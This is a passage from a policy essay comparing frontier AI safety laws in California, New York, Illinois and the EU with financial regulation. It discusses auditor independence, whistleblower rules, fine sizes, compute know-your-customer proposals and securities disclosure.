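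Illinois also leaves the developer to choose and pay its auditor. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, a year before the company collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect audit firms and limiting what else those firms may sell to the companies they audit. The Illinois law creates no such board, and its ban on financial interests may not cover consulting contracts.

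In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. New York already charges developers a share of its office's costs, and Illinois will do the same, so either state could pay for audits this way if it changed its law.

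Employees are the other independent source of information. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues over retaliation in California and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a problem has to rely on general employment law. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

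Unlike American securities law, none of these laws pays people for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million, and its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which may be less than the value of the stock a senior researcher at a frontier developer would risk by speaking up.

### What a violation costs

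Breaking a rule is profitable when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17 hours' worth. For a company with $10 billion, it is less than an hour's worth. Suppose an honest incident report would delay a new model and cost the developer $10 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, the developer would be $9 million better off not reporting and paying the fine. With a $3 million fine for a repeated violation, it would still be $7 million better off.

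If the same company had $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, and a 4% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small developers face a real threat too. By contrast, the state laws require frontier developers of any size to report incidents but provide fines only for those with more than $500 million in revenue.

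New York's legislature first passed fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. It came after a White House order that sought to curb state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

A developer that hides an incident may lose more than the fine. Business customers may leave, victims may sue, and lawmakers may respond with stricter rules. For a company whose customers trust it with their data, these losses could far exceed $1 million, but they depend on the public finding out, and the reports are secret. Current state fines can get companies to meet easy duties, such as publishing a framework, which most large developers already did voluntarily. They are too small to make a company report something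 it badly wants to hide.

### Identity checks for computing power

The most direct borrowing from banking is a "know-your-customer" scheme for companies that rent out advanced computing power, which Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in October 2023. A provider would verify the identity of anyone buying more than a set amount, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government, which could then restrict them. The threshold would change as the technology did. One aim was to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in a data center abroad. A provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip.

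The scheme has an advantage over the banking rules it is modeled on, because very few customers matter. Training a model with 10^26 calculations on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $139 million. A provider would not need software to pick this customer out of millions, and it could spend weeks on the background check.

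A draft rule that the US Commerce Department published in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks, and the department could have barred particular customers or countries. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training were based on one that President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department has not made the rule final. In May 2025 it instead warned cloud companies that they may need a license if they know a customer will use their chips to train AI for certain military or weapons purposes.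 The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but license requirements of this kind restrict particular customers without creating a general duty to identify customers.

Cloud companies objected to the draft's cost and said foreign customers would move to foreign providers, as depositors moved to tax havens that had signed no treaties. The rule left out American customers, so a foreign company could have avoided it by renting through an American subsidiary. A customer could also split its purchases to avoid being reported, renting $28 million of computing from each of five providers. This is harder than splitting up cash, because chips in different places must constantly exchange results during training, but methods for training across sites are improving. In its code, the EU AI Office asks developers to tell it about advances in such methods. A longer-term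 problem is that better methods could let a developer build the same model with a tenth of the computing power. A fixed threshold would then miss that developer, and a lower one would bring in many harmless customers.

If the rule covered American developers, some cloud providers would be reporting on their own investments. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while renting it computers. For customers they have no stake in, such as an unknown company with $139 million to spend and no public products, the checks would cost little and would probably be worth having.

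### What shareholders learn

Several AI developers already have securities disclosure duties. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all train large models and are listed in New York. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus showed that it lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million.

Such figures are useful evidence about a company's incentives. A company that loses nine times its revenue needs new money soon, and new money tends to follow new models. Alphabet told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on capital projects, mostly computing for AI, which was about twice as much as the year before. Spending on that scale makes it expensive to hold back a finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic grew very large as private companies, with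 no duty to publish accounts. For years, some of the best evidence about OpenAI's finances came from its shareholder Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion.

Listed companies reveal less about dangers. Alphabet and Microsoft have warned investors about flawed or harmful AI since 2018, but in general language that mainly protects them from lawsuits. American law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may not include risks to other people. For example, $1 billion in damage is enough for California to call an incident catastrophic, but it is only about 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue. The state laws, by contrast, don't count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

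Shareholders might learn of a model's theft before California officials do. Since 2023, listed American companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Securities law has the most force against false statements about safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it knew of a safety problem with the flight-control software. The SEC treated this as misleading investors, and in 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle. Its former chief executive paid $1 million, which is also the most California can fine a company for a false statement about its AI. The ban on securities fraud also covers private companies that sell shares, but it gives companies much more reason to be honest about their tests than to run them.

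### Limits of the comparison

In finance, people could learn which rules worked because there were many cases to study. Denmark could audit 20,000 taxpayers at random, and Hong Kong's banks can check their thresholds against thousands of alerts. If frontier AI developers have one reportable incident a year between them, nobody will be able to tell whether a year without reports means safer models, concealment or luck. With so few reports, the office that receives them may also lose the staff who know how to handle them.

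AI incidents also lack a common unit. A payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and two banks record it. No second party keeps a matching record of what a model did inside its developer's systems. Companies don't agree on what counts as an incident either, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the EU code leaves the criteria for reporting open. Payments were once less orderly too, and reporting duties helped to standardise them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents California's law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. That is a sound reason to start with reports, provided that companies file enough of them to learn from. Broadening the reporting triggers to cover near misses would help with this.

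The most serious objection is that a report comes after the event. A tax office can recover unpaid tax with interest, and a court can order a bank to compensate its victims, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous virus or call back a stolen model that thousands of people have copied. The threat of punishment is also weak, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether rules centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk, and finds that California's law only partly or vaguely meets the principles it was tested against.

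Financial regulation uses more than reports to prevent disasters. Banks must hold capital against losses before they occur, European trading firms must test their algorithms away from the live market, and supervisors can close a bank before it becomes insolvent. The same reasoning appears in Polinsky and Shavell's example of a chemical tank, where a firm can be punished for unsafe storage before anything leaks. The closest equivalents in the AI laws are the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, the audits in Illinois and the EU's power to examine a model and order changes. California's emergency office will receive the summaries, but if one alarms its staff, the law lets them do little more than pass it on.
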